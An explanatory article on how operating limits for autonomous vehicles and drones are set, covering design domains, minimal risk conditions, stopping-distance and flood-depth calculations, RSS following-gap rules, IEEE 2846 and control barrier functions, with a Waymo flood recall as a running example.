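# Operating limits for autonomous vehicles: how designers set lines a vehicle must not cross, and who decides them

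## What an operating limit is

An operating limit is a boundary on where, when or how a vehicle may drive itself. Every autonomous vehicle has many. A company that runs driverless taxis may keep them off certain roads and out of heavy rain, cap their speed, and set the minimum gap they leave to the car in front. A public authority may add its own limits. People set most limits, but a few come directly from physics. For example, no software can stop a car as quickly on a wet road as on a dry one.

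A flooded street involves most kinds of limit. Suppose a driverless car approaches a dip in the road on a night of heavy rain. From fifty metres away, it is hard to tell whether any water in the dip is two centimetres deep or forty. On 18 November 2026, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), several cars belonging to the American robotaxi company Waymo could not get through flooded streets during a storm. They caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in San Francisco.

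### The driving system and its levels

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a human watching the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, defines the driving task in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The definition excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations. The ADS therefore has to handle a dip in the road once the car reaches it, but sending the car across town in a storm is a separate decision. A limit can apply to either.

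SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its document J3016. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), uses the term "automated driving system" (ADS) only for Levels 3 to 5, since at lower levels a human drives and the machine helps.

- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when it requests help or fails.
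- **Level 4:** the system drives in certain conditions and must also cope alone when something goes wrong. Waymo's driverless taxis are of this kind.
- **Level 5:** the system copes alone, and the restriction to certain conditions falls away.

Sources differ on how much of the operating limit remains at Level 5. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, treats a Level 5 system as able to operate everywhere. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) summarises J3016 more narrowly, saying that Level 5 covers all on-road conditions that a driver could manage. The narrower reading is better, because a Level 5 car still could not ford a river.

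The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the human and the system, and they are a poor guide to how well the system drives. A Level 4 shuttle that moves slowly around a campus has a higher level than a Level 3 car on a busy motorway, even though driving on the motorway is harder.

### The conditions a system is built for, and what happens when they end

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions (roads, places, speeds, weather, times) for which the makers of an automated driving system (ADS) designed it. An international vocabulary of transport terms gives the example of a feature that works only on fully access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

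An ODD is specific to a particular system, not to a stretch of road. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, stresses that it changes whenever the vehicle's sensors or design change. Two robotaxis from different makers could reach the same dip in the same rain, with one inside its ODD and the other outside.

If rain becomes heavier than the ODD allows while a Level 4 car is moving, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The California DMV defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The United Nations forum that adopted the first global ADS rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) has a near-identical concept. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation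 document* calls it a "mitigation risk condition" and describes a vehicle fully stopped with its parking brake on.

Stopping on a wide shoulder with the hazard lights flashing clearly qualifies. Stopping in a live traffic lane is harder to classify, so the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best stop this ADS can achieve in its present state. The *expected* condition is the best stop a working ADS could achieve, given the road and the state of the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, both conditions are a halt in the lane. If the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the shoulder, the attainable condition is a halt in the lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. In that case the ADS has failed, even if it achieves the attainable condition.

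Without this requirement, Level 4 would mean very little. If whatever stop a system can manage counted as its minimal risk condition, any system that reliably stops somewhere would always reach one, and Level 3 would be indistinguishable from Level 4. That reasoning seems right, but as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society concedes, someone has to decide where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator falls on. At the dip, a robotaxi that halts in its lane has done what it should if water has closed a narrow road to everyone and there is nowhere to pull over. It has fallen short if it could safely have pulled over and only a fault in the ADS kept it in the lane.

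### Physical, design and authorised limits

The limits discussed so far have different origins. A **physical limit** is something the machine cannot do, whatever its software commands. In *Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guide for safety engineers, Hawkins describes two ways a vehicle can reach its limits. It may fail to perceive its surroundings well enough, as when low sun dazzles a camera, or it may be unable to act reliably, as when water or ice lengthens its stopping distance. The dip could cause both problems, because a camera sees the surface of the water but not the road beneath, and a tyre that has lost contact with the road cannot steer.

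A **design limit** is one the designer chooses, normally short of the physical limit. The gap between the two is the margin, which allows for delay, error and uncertainty. Engineers calculate it from factors such as braking distances and reaction times. An ODD is a set of design limits.

An **authorised limit** is a line that a public authority sets or approves. In California, the company usually proposes this limit. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer names the ODD in its application and certifies that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. Deployment may not begin until the department approves. The department may also impose its own restrictions on a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather when public safety requires, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,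 Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Each kind of line encloses a set of situations, where a situation is some combination of place, weather, speed and traffic. Let *P* be the situations the vehicle can physically handle, *D* those its designer allows, and *A* those the authority allows. When things are in order the sets nest:

*A* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *P*

In words, the designer built the car for everything the authority permits (*A*), and the car can do everything the designer allows (*D*). *A* may be much smaller than *D*. A car that leaves *A* but stays within *D* breaks the law without necessarily endangering anyone.

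Part of *A* can lie outside *D*. For example, a company might hold a permit for every street in a county in all weathers, even though its engineers never designed the cars for snow. The permit doesn't make the cars any better at driving in snow, so the outcome depends on which limit the company applies. If the software holds the cars to *D*, they stay in the depot when it snows and the extra permission does no harm. If the company treats the permit as the limit, the cars go out in snow they weren't designed for.

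A gap between *D* and *P* is worse. The designer has allowed something the vehicle cannot do, and checking the car against its design limits does not help, because the limits are wrong. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. The event led to a recall, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, gives the chronology. An authority that approves limits based on the maker's own description can easily approve the error too.

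*P* also changes. Worn tyres shrink it, and so does the deer. Its edge is uncertain too, although the diagram shows neat rings. Felske and colleagues describe a NATO model of ground-vehicle mobility that estimates the probability of a vehicle getting across given terrain, with soil strength and moisture among the inputs. Older methods assumed a definite answer. Whether a vehicle can get through a flooded dip is similarly uncertain. The designer rarely knows exactly where the physical limit lies, so part of the margin allows for that uncertainty.

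### Limits on conditions, motion and places

Limits also differ in what they restrict. A limit on **conditions** rules out driving in certain circumstances, such as heavy rain, fog or darkness. A limit on **motion** restricts what the vehicle does from moment to moment, such as its speed or its distance from the car ahead. A limit on **places** restricts where the vehicle may go, for example by keeping it out of a closed lane or off a particular bridge. A geofence is a boundary on a map that the vehicle's software treats as a line it must not cross, whether to enter an area or to leave one.

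This division cuts across the earlier one, which makes nine combinations. The flooded dip can supply an example of each:

| | Conditions | Motion | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical limit** | Heavy rain and spray shorten the range of the sensors | Tyres on standing water brake and steer badly | The water in the dip is deeper than the car can wade |
| **Design limit** | The operator sends out no cars during a flood warning | The car stops short of water of unknown depth | The operator's map closes low-lying fast roads on wet days |
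| **Authorised limit** | The state bars the fleet from driving in heavy rain | The state caps the fleet's speed | Emergency officials order the cars out of the street |

In California, emergency officials can send a message marking an "avoidance area", and the DMV requires the manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The limits in each column apply at different times. A limit on conditions can apply before the car leaves the depot. Waymo used this kind of limit when it suspended service on 18 November, though cars had already got stuck by then. The company attributed the suspension to heavy rain and localised flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). A limit on places can apply when the software plans the route. If the forecast was wrong and the map does not mark the dip, only the limits on motion remain,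 and they depend on the car detecting the water in time and treating it as something to stop for.

An ODD does not cover all three columns equally. It includes conditions and places, and often a top speed. Shakeri gives the example of a system restricted to motorways, where the law prohibits pedestrians, and to speeds of up to 60 km/h. The rule that keeps a car two seconds behind the one in front is normally not part of the ODD, because it governs how the car drives within the ODD.

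### Where the idea came from

Aircraft designers had the idea first. They plot a flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude and load within which an aeroplane can fly without stalling or breaking. For cars, the common reference is J3016, which SAE first published in 2014, and the closest equivalent to an envelope is the operational design domain (ODD). The main difference is that a car's ODD has far more to do with its surroundings, because a car shares the road with other people. Regulators of autonomous ships use the term "operational envelope", and European drone rules use "operational volume" for the block of airspace a flight must stay inside. Felske and colleagues want a separate version of the ODD for farm machines, because a harvester's speed and path depend on the work it is doing as well as on the ground.

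### Lines as choices

Only the top row of the table describes a physical limit. A given car stalls or floats at some depth of water, which engineers can measure. That measurement does not settle whether the car should stop at half that depth, a tenth of it, or any standing water at all. A cautious limit strands passengers and blocks streets, as San Francisco found, while a looser one will eventually lead to the loss of a car. Waymo changed its limit within a day after its car drove on through the flood. On 20 April 2026, the company used weather controls and map changes to rule out more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded fast road, according to NHTSA, although the cars' physical limits had not changed.

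Regulators also choose where to set limits. California bars heavy driverless trucks from most local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, even if a particular truck could cope well there. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies this by the complexity of residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores. It also says the department planned to require truck companies to submit every route they would use, but dropped the plan when they objected to the burden. Since these limits could have been set differently, the central question about operating limits is who gets to set them and who is accountable when one turns out to be in the wrong place.

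## From physical limits to design limits

A designer sets a speed limit for a driverless car by starting from a physical limit the car cannot change, such as the grip of its tyres, and calculating a maximum speed that its software can check against. The calculation takes only a few lines, and most of the judgement is in choosing the values that go into it.

### From stopping distance to speed limit

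Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* detects a fallen branch in its lane. For a short time *t*, while the software recognises the branch and the brakes take hold, the car carries on at full speed and covers a distance *v·t*. It then slows at a steady rate *a*. Stopping takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the braking itself uses up *v*²/(2*a*). The total is:

*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

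A car travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) with a half-second delay covers 14.5 m before it begins to slow. Braking at 6 m/s², a firm stop on a decent surface, adds 70 m, for a total of about 85 m. On a slippery wet road the car may brake at only 3 m/s², so braking takes 140 m and the total is about 155 m.

That is a fact about the machine. To get a limit out of it, the designer runs the formula backwards. Say the sensors reliably detect a branch at a distance *D* of 120 m. The highest speed from which the car can stop in that distance is:

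*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*) − *at*

With *a* at 3 m/s² and *t* at half a second, this gives just over 25 m/s, or about 90 km/h. The designer can now set a wet-road limit of 25 m/s that the software can apply. Exceeding it is dangerous because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car doing 29 m/s (about 104 km/h) on that road would still be travelling at about 52 km/h when it reached the branch.

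The calculation assumes the obstacle is standing still. The safe gap to a moving car needs a different calculation, because the car in front also travels some distance before it stops.

### Grip is shared, and it changes

The braking rate depends on the tyres. The most force a tyre can exert on the road is the weight it carries multiplied by a coefficient of friction, μ, which depends on the tyre and the surface. The vehicle's weight cancels out, so the maximum braking rate is μ*g*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s².

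A tyre has no separate supply of grip for steering. Braking and cornering draw on the same total, and engineers usually draw the constraint as a circle:

(braking)² + (cornering)² ≤ (μ*g*)²

On a bend with a radius of 300 m, a car at 25 m/s needs about 2.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration to stay in its lane. If the wet road allows 3 m/s² in total, only 2.2 m/s² is left for braking at first, though more becomes available as the car slows. The car then needs about 128 m to stop, compared with 117 m on a straight road, so it can't stop before the branch at 120 m. Full braking also leaves no grip for steering, so a designer can't count on the car braking hard and swerving at the same time.

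The physical limit also changes during a trip. Tyres clear less water as they wear, so they grip wet roads less well. Extra load has little effect until the brakes overheat or reach their maximum, because it raises the available grip and the force needed in equal measure. Sensors can degrade within minutes. If spray cuts the reliable detection range from 120 m to 80 m, the wet-road speed limit drops from 25 m/s to about 20 m/s, even with the same grip.

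Grip also falls once a tyre starts to slide. *Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows* (Smith, Modra and colleagues, 2017) reprints standard values for the friction coefficient, μ. On wet asphalt, μ peaks at 0.50 to 0.70 and drops to between 0.45 and 0.60 in a slide. On hard-packed snow, it drops from 0.20 to 0.15. A car that has just gone over the limit therefore has less grip to recover with than it had just before.

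This is one reason why a line drawn exactly at the physical limit comes too late, and delay is another. Suppose a rule requires the car to brake when the branch is 140 m away, which is the true braking distance from 29 m/s on the slippery road. The car travels 14.5 m during the half-second delay, so it hits the branch at about 34 km/h, even though the figure was correct and the car followed the rule.

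### How deep is too deep

Water on the road sets a different physical limit, because a car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. If a car weighs about 2,200 kg and has roughly 8 m² of underbody, each centimetre of water above its floor supports another 80 kg, so the car floats when the water is about 28 cm above the floor. The height of the floor above the road adds to that depth. Jaguar gives a ground clearance of 174 mm for its I-PACE, an electric car that Waymo has used as a robotaxi. With that clearance, the car would float in about 45 cm of water.

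This calculation treats the car as a sealed, flat-bottomed box, and real cars can stand in somewhat deeper water before they float. Smith and colleagues, at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), stood two cars in a tank, filled it to various depths and winched them sideways to find the force at which the tyres lost grip. For their 2.5-tonne Nissan Patrol, the same box calculation, using length times width as the footprint, gives a floating depth of about 77 cm, but the rear wheels didn't lose all grip until 97 cm. For a small Toyota Yaris it gives about 30 cm, but the car floated at 60 cm. Both errors are on the safe side, presumably because water gets into the engine bay and wheel arches, and the body isn't a box.

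Flotation is a poor place to set the limit, because a car becomes hard to control well before it floats. The Patrol's rear tyres resisted about 9.5 kN on a wet floor, 7.1 kN in 50 cm of water and 4.5 kN in 73 cm, so they had lost more than half of their grip while all the car's wheels were still on the ground. The weight of passengers increases grip. In roughly 40 cm of water, the Yaris's rear tyres resisted 2.8 kN with only a driver's weight aboard and 4.9 kN with the weight of four people. A robotaxi has no driver, so its physical limit is lowest when it has no passengers.

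Floodwater also tends to move. Leaving out a small uplift term, Smith and colleagues treat a car as stable while

μ(*W* − *B*) > ½ρ*AC*·*u*²

The left side is the car's grip, which is its weight *W* minus the buoyancy *B*, all multiplied by the coefficient of friction. The right side is the push of the current, where ρ is the density of water, *A* is the submerged area of the car's side, *C* is a drag coefficient and *u* is the speed of the flow. Deeper water reduces grip and increases the push, and doubling the current's speed quadruples the push.

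For planning purposes, they recommend still-water limits of 30 cm for a small car and 50 cm for a large four-wheel drive. In water flowing at 3 m/s, the limits fall to 15 cm and 30 cm. Advertised wading depths are much higher. The Ford Ranger's was 80 cm, which Smith and colleagues call alarming because at that depth a current of about 2 m/s could wash a four-wheel drive off a causeway. A wading depth may well be accurate for a slow crossing of still water over a firm bed, but on a flooded road the water may be moving or the bed may be soft.

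Official advice sets a much lower limit. VICSES's *15 to float*, a campaign by the State Emergency Service in the Australian state of Victoria, warns that 15 cm of water is enough for a small vehicle to start floating. The campaign draws on research from UNSW, whose *How floodwaters can turn cars into death traps* (2016) reports that water 15 cm deep and flowing at only 3.6 km/h moved a Toyota Yaris.

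The full test results do not support this. The Yaris showed no clear loss of grip in 15 cm of still water. By the equation above, a current of 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) at that depth pushes on the car with about 0.6 kN, while its grip is more than 3 kN even on a pessimistic value of μ. At 3 m/s the push rises to nearly 6 kN, which is enough to move the car. The slogan is therefore roughly right only for fast water, but it is still a sensible rule for a driver who cannot tell at night how fast the water is moving.

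An automated car has the same difficulty. If it cannot distinguish two centimetres of water from forty in a dip fifty metres away, its measurement error is almost as large as the 45 cm at which it floats, and subtracting the error leaves almost nothing. The software then cannot use a depth limit, and the workable design limit is a blunter one, to stop short of any water of unknown depth. A car that slows and drives on, as one did in the flood that led to Waymo's recall, risks entering water that is too deep. Smith and colleagues discourage people from using their thresholds at the roadside for much the same reason, adding that the flood may have washed away the road underneath.

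### A drone's two boundaries

European drone guidance publishes this kind of derivation, with default values. It uses the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The current European version is in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

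The operator begins with the **flight geography**, the block of air in which the drone normally flies. The **contingency volume** surrounds it. A drone that enters this layer is in an abnormal situation, and it or its pilot must immediately stop, turn back or land. The **ground risk buffer** is the strip of ground beyond that, where the drone should come down if it leaves the contingency volume out of control.

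The width of the contingency volume is a sum of five distances. For a multirotor drone flying at 10 m/s, the defaults give:

| Component | Default | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning error | 3 m | 3 m |
| Error in holding position | 3 m | 3 m |
| Map error | 1 m | 1 m |
| Reaction distance | 1 second at full speed | 10 m |
| Stopping distance | ½*v*²/(*g*·tan θ), with θ = 45° | 5.1 m |
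| **Total** | | **22.1 m** |

The reaction and stopping distances come from the same formula as the car's, but with *g*·tan θ in place of *a*, because a drone brakes by tilting at an angle θ. The other 7 m allow for possible errors in the drone's apparent position. The drone has two boundaries, an inner one that triggers action and an outer one that the action should keep it from reaching. Aircraft protection systems likewise act before the wing stalls.

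The ground risk buffer depends on how the drone would fall. If the drone flies at up to 100 m, the contingency volume reaches 113.1 m once the operator allows for altitude error, reaction time and how far the drone may climb while stopping. The simple rule sets the buffer's width to that height plus half the drone's width, which gives 113.85 m for a drone 1.5 m across. Operators of multirotors may instead calculate the path of a falling object, leaving out wind and air resistance, which gives 48.77 m.

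For fixed-wing drones, the way the flight ends matters even more. EASA gives the example of a drone that flies at 30 m/s and can glide 20 m for every metre of height it loses. The buffer has to be almost 3 km wide if the emergency system only cuts the motor, but 151 m is enough if the system also sets the control surfaces so that the drone cannot glide. *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, guidance from the British regulator, the UK CAA, also lists glide ratio as a factor that may help determine the size of the buffer.

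EASA presents its figures as illustrations, and they need checking. The sample form in the same document gives a contingency volume 34.5 m wide, but the values listed on the form add up to 19.6 m.

### Choosing the values

Each input to the formulas is a choice, which makes them less objective than they look. Friction is the clearest example. The table below applies the stopping formula, with a half-second delay, to the lowest peak friction value in Smith and colleagues' range for each surface and to their worst-case figure for flooded roads.

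| Surface | μ | Stopping distance from 29 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop in 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.80 | 68 m | 40 m/s |
| Wet asphalt | 0.50 | 100 m | 32 m/s |
| Flooded road, worst case | 0.30 | 157 m | 25 m/s |
| Hard-packed snow | 0.20 | 229 m | 21 m/s |
| Ice | 0.10 | 443 m | 15 m/s |

The 25 m/s limit worked out earlier already contains a margin because it is based on a road considerably more slippery than ordinary wet asphalt. A designer who assumed ordinary wet asphalt would set the limit for the same car in the same rain at 32 m/s.

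The worst-case friction coefficient of 0.3 dates from 1967, when two engineers, Bonham and Hattersley, started from 0.5 for a smooth, wet country causeway. They took off 10% because tyres resist sideways force less well than braking, 20% because grip falls from its peak once a tyre slides, and another 20% for debris under the wheels. That left 0.29, which they rounded to 0.3. Half a century later, Smith and colleagues measured 0.75 on the wet concrete floor of their laboratory but still used 0.3 for real floods, reasoning that roads under floodwater are rarely clean or even. Nobody has measured friction under a real flood well enough to say how much of the gap is a deliberate safety margin and how much reflects uncertainty about real conditions.

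Detection range involves a similar choice, because "reliably detected at 120 m" could mean many things. Suppose a sensor in tests detects a dark branch on a wet road at 160 m or more in half of all encounters, at 120 m or more in 99 out of 100, and at 80 m or more in 9,999 out of 10,000. With braking at 3 m/s², those ranges allow speeds of about 29, 25 and 20 m/s. A fleet that meets a thousand such branches a year would detect about 500 of them too late at the highest speed, ten at the middle speed, and one every ten years at the lowest. No formula can determine which speed is right, because that depends on how often branches fall, what a collision would do, and how much harm someone has decided to accept.

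The SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which EASA justifies as no worse than the risk from crewed aircraft. Designers can work back from a target like that. In *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) assumes that an off-the-shelf drone fails about once in a hundred flight hours. For higher-risk flights, it wants the drone to leave its permitted volume less than once in ten thousand hours. An operator has to make up this hundredfold difference with better equipment or evidence that the drone is more reliable than assumed.

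Designers also choose how to combine the margins. In the drone table, position errors of 3, 3 and 1 m add up to 7 m, which assumes that every error is at its largest and points the same way. If the errors were independent, a statistician would take the square root of the sum of their squares and get 4.4 m. Simple addition is cruder but safer, and anyone reviewing the application can check it in seconds.

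### What a margin costs

Larger margins leave less room to fly. Suppose a drone operator controls a square field 300 m across and wants to fly at heights of up to 100 m. With the simple rule for the ground buffer, the two layers take up 136 m on every side, leaving a square 28 m across, less than 1% of the field's area. With the falling-object calculation, the usable square is 158 m across, or 28% of the area.

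A slightly larger buffer can also bring stricter requirements. FOCA rates a whole flight by the riskiest ground beneath any of its volumes, so if even the outer edge of the buffer touches a populated area, the operator must meet the requirements for flying over one. Operators who would rather not do the detailed calculation can use FOCA's rule of thumb, which sets the width of the contingency volume to the distance flown in ten seconds at cruising speed. For the drone in the table, that makes the volume 100 m wide instead of 22.1 m.

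An operator can use a smaller safety margin if evidence supports it. EASA's sample form shows an operator entering a satellite positioning error of 0.5 m instead of the default 3 m, with a space to give the reason. This seems a good arrangement, since the default is cautious and the party that gains from a smaller margin has to justify it. Similarly, a car that could reliably detect branches at 155 m could travel at 29 m/s on the slippery road with no loss of safety.

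Cautious speed limits make trips longer. A 30 km motorway trip takes 20 minutes at 25 m/s and under 16 minutes at 32 m/s. Driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic may also add risk, because other drivers have to brake and overtake. A limit that halts a robotaxi service in any rain removes the robotaxi's own risk, but some of its passengers will then drive themselves through the same storm.

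A limit can restrict a vehicle less if it changes with the conditions. Garikapati, Liu and Huo (2024), in *Systematic Selective Limits Application Using Decision-Making Engines to Enhance Safety*, object to the usual practice of fixing limits in a vehicle's firmware for its whole life. They propose four sets of limits, with software that picks one according to the situation, and use driving in rain as their example. As the friction table shows, a single fixed limit that suited the worst road the car might meet would hold it to 25 m/s even on a dry day.

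The car could dangerously pick the wrong set. Suppose it calculates its speed limit assuming that it can brake at 6 m/s², which would allow 35 m/s with 120 m of detection range, but the road allows only 3 m/s². It would reach the branch at almost 90 km/h. Hawkins advises designers to restrict the permitted conditions further wherever they cannot demonstrate enough safety within them. This advice also applies to switching between sets. If the car cannot distinguish a wet road from a slippery one, it should keep to the limit for the slippery one whenever it rains.

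## Keeping the vehicle's motion inside its limits

A limit of 25 m/s on a wet road works only if software applies it, many times a second, to whatever the car is about to do. The planning software in a driverless car typically scores possible paths for progress, comfort and distance from other vehicles, and picks the best. If a limit is part of the score, it is a soft limit, because a large enough gain in progress can outweigh the penalty for crossing it. To make it a hard limit, which no gain can outweigh, engineers take it out of the score and require every command to meet it.

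Engineers have three well-developed ways to keep a vehicle's motion inside its limits: a rule for the gap to other vehicles, a filter on each command, and a simple controller held in reserve. They can prove mathematically that each works, but only for a model of the car and the road, and that model uses the same uncertain numbers as the formula for stopping distance.

### A rule for the gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues for RSS by estimating how much driving it would take to show a car's safety through road tests instead. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about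 a billion hours of test driving, or 30 billion miles, and the tests would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a proposal to prove that a car obeys rules under which it never causes a collision. The car can still be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape a neighbour that swerves into it. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. The simplest is not to hit the car in front, and others include not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is blocked.

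In the worst case that this rule covers, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and during that moment it happens to be accelerating. It then brakes, less hard than the car in front, until both have stopped. The smallest gap that avoids a collision is

*d* = *v·t* + ½*p·t*² + (*v* + *p·t*)²/(2*a*) − *w*²/(2*b*)

or zero if the result is negative, where:

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car
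- *t* is the rear car's response time
- *p* is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- *a* is the braking rate the rear car is sure to reach afterwards
- *b* is the hardest braking the designer expects from the front car

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car might brake at 8 m/s². During the half-second the rear car covers 12.75 m and speeds up to 26 m/s. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 67.6 m to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 m, so the gap must be at least 41 m. If the designer assumes that the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², the minimum gap rises to 58 m.

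The speeds and the road are the same in both cases, but changing one assumption moves the limit by 17 m. Whoever chooses the parameters therefore also chooses the limit. The two-second gap that many human drivers learn to keep, which is 50 m at this speed, would be allowed under one value and prohibited under the other.

Papers differ on what *a* means. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) treats it as the hardest *comfortable* braking. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), an analysis supported by Intel, which then owned Mobileye, treats it as the least braking the car can be relied on to achieve. A car can easily exceed a comfortable 4 m/s² on dry asphalt, but it may not manage 2 m/s² on hard-packed snow, in which case only the second definition is safe.

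When the gap falls below *d*, RSS requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may accelerate no harder than *p*. It must then brake at a rate of at least *a* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof that this works is short. If the front car brakes harder than the rear one, then once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it positive at both. So a car will never hit the car in front if it always either has a safe gap or is making a proper response that it began in time. In 2022 Hasuo noted that such proofs existed only on paper, where human errors are easy to miss. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gave computer-checked proofs for cars travelling the same way and for cars meeting head-on.

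The proof holds only if the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues found that if the rear car has better brakes, the original formula can miss a collision. In the calculation, the rear car passes through the front car partway through braking but still stops behind it. They added a second formula for this case, which finds the smallest gap while both cars are moving.

### The numbers that IEEE 2846 leaves blank

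In 2022, IEEE, an engineers' association, issued IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions behind models such as RSS. It applies to any safety model, whichever company wrote it. For each of a set of common situations, the standard lists the quantities about other road users that a model must bound (IEEE, 2022). When one car follows another, the only quantity listed is the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed, how quickly the person might turn, and response time.

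The standard gives these bounds as symbols, without values. It requires a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead, for example, but does not specify whether that is 6 m/s² or 10 m/s². The bound only has to cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It is technically possible for a car to hit a fallen boulder and stop almost instantly, and this happens at some rate, but the definition does not specify how rare an event must be before a designer may ignore it.

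IEEE's overview calls the standard the only one to provide a framework for acceptable risk. That is generous, because most of the risk depends on numbers the standard leaves out. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the standard also doesn't settle how a vehicle's ODD should affect the assumptions.

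A companion guide, IEEE 3321, followed in April 2025 with steps for choosing and validating values. An amendment in May 2026 added more situations and kinds of road user. IEEE (2026) lists eight companies as the working group's voting members, including Waymo, Nvidia and Amazon's robotaxi firm Zoox. Regulators sometimes attend as observers.

Designers could take the values from traffic data, but the values would depend heavily on which traffic was recorded. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applies the standard's method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2 m/s². The video seems to include no emergency stops, so the figure describes ordinary driving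 on that campus. A designer who used it for a motorway would be assuming that vehicles there never make emergency stops.

Regulations set a few values. A German rule lets designers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the figures in a model from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping: a reaction time of 0.75 s, braking of 6 m/s² for the automated car and 7 m/s² for the other vehicle, and 2 m between them when stopped. The table applies these and other values to two cars travelling at 25 m/s.

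| Assumptions | Response time | Own braking | Front car's braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes as on the Aachen campus | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 1 m |
| UN Regulation 157 | 0.75 s | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 28 m |
| Worked example | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 41 m |
| German rule for the front car | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 49 m |
| Example values in Hasuo | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 50 m |
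| Worked example, gentler own braking | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | Unlimited | 80 m |

The UN row leaves out acceleration during the response time and includes the 2 m at standstill. The campus row uses the formula that Koopman and colleagues added, because the original gives zero. The last row is the safest, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because treating every car ahead as stationary would keep traffic from flowing normally. They conclude that regulation should set the values, since the values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

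### Filtering each command

RSS gives a separate rule for each traffic situation. A control barrier function is more general, and can express any limit that depends on the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. The designer writes a function *h*(*x*) of the state *x* that is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative outside. The vehicle is within its limit as long as

*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

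Checking this alone would be too late, because a car can reach the line at a speed that carries it across. The method therefore also restricts how quickly *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

Here *γ* is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far inside the limit, *h* is large and can fall quickly. Near the limit it can fall only slowly, and at the limit it cannot fall at all. If a vehicle starts inside the limit and every command meets this condition, *h* never becomes negative.

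The software filters the planner's commands. It checks each command against the condition and leaves it unchanged if it passes. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that does pass. Finding that command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. Ames and colleagues demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control in 2014.

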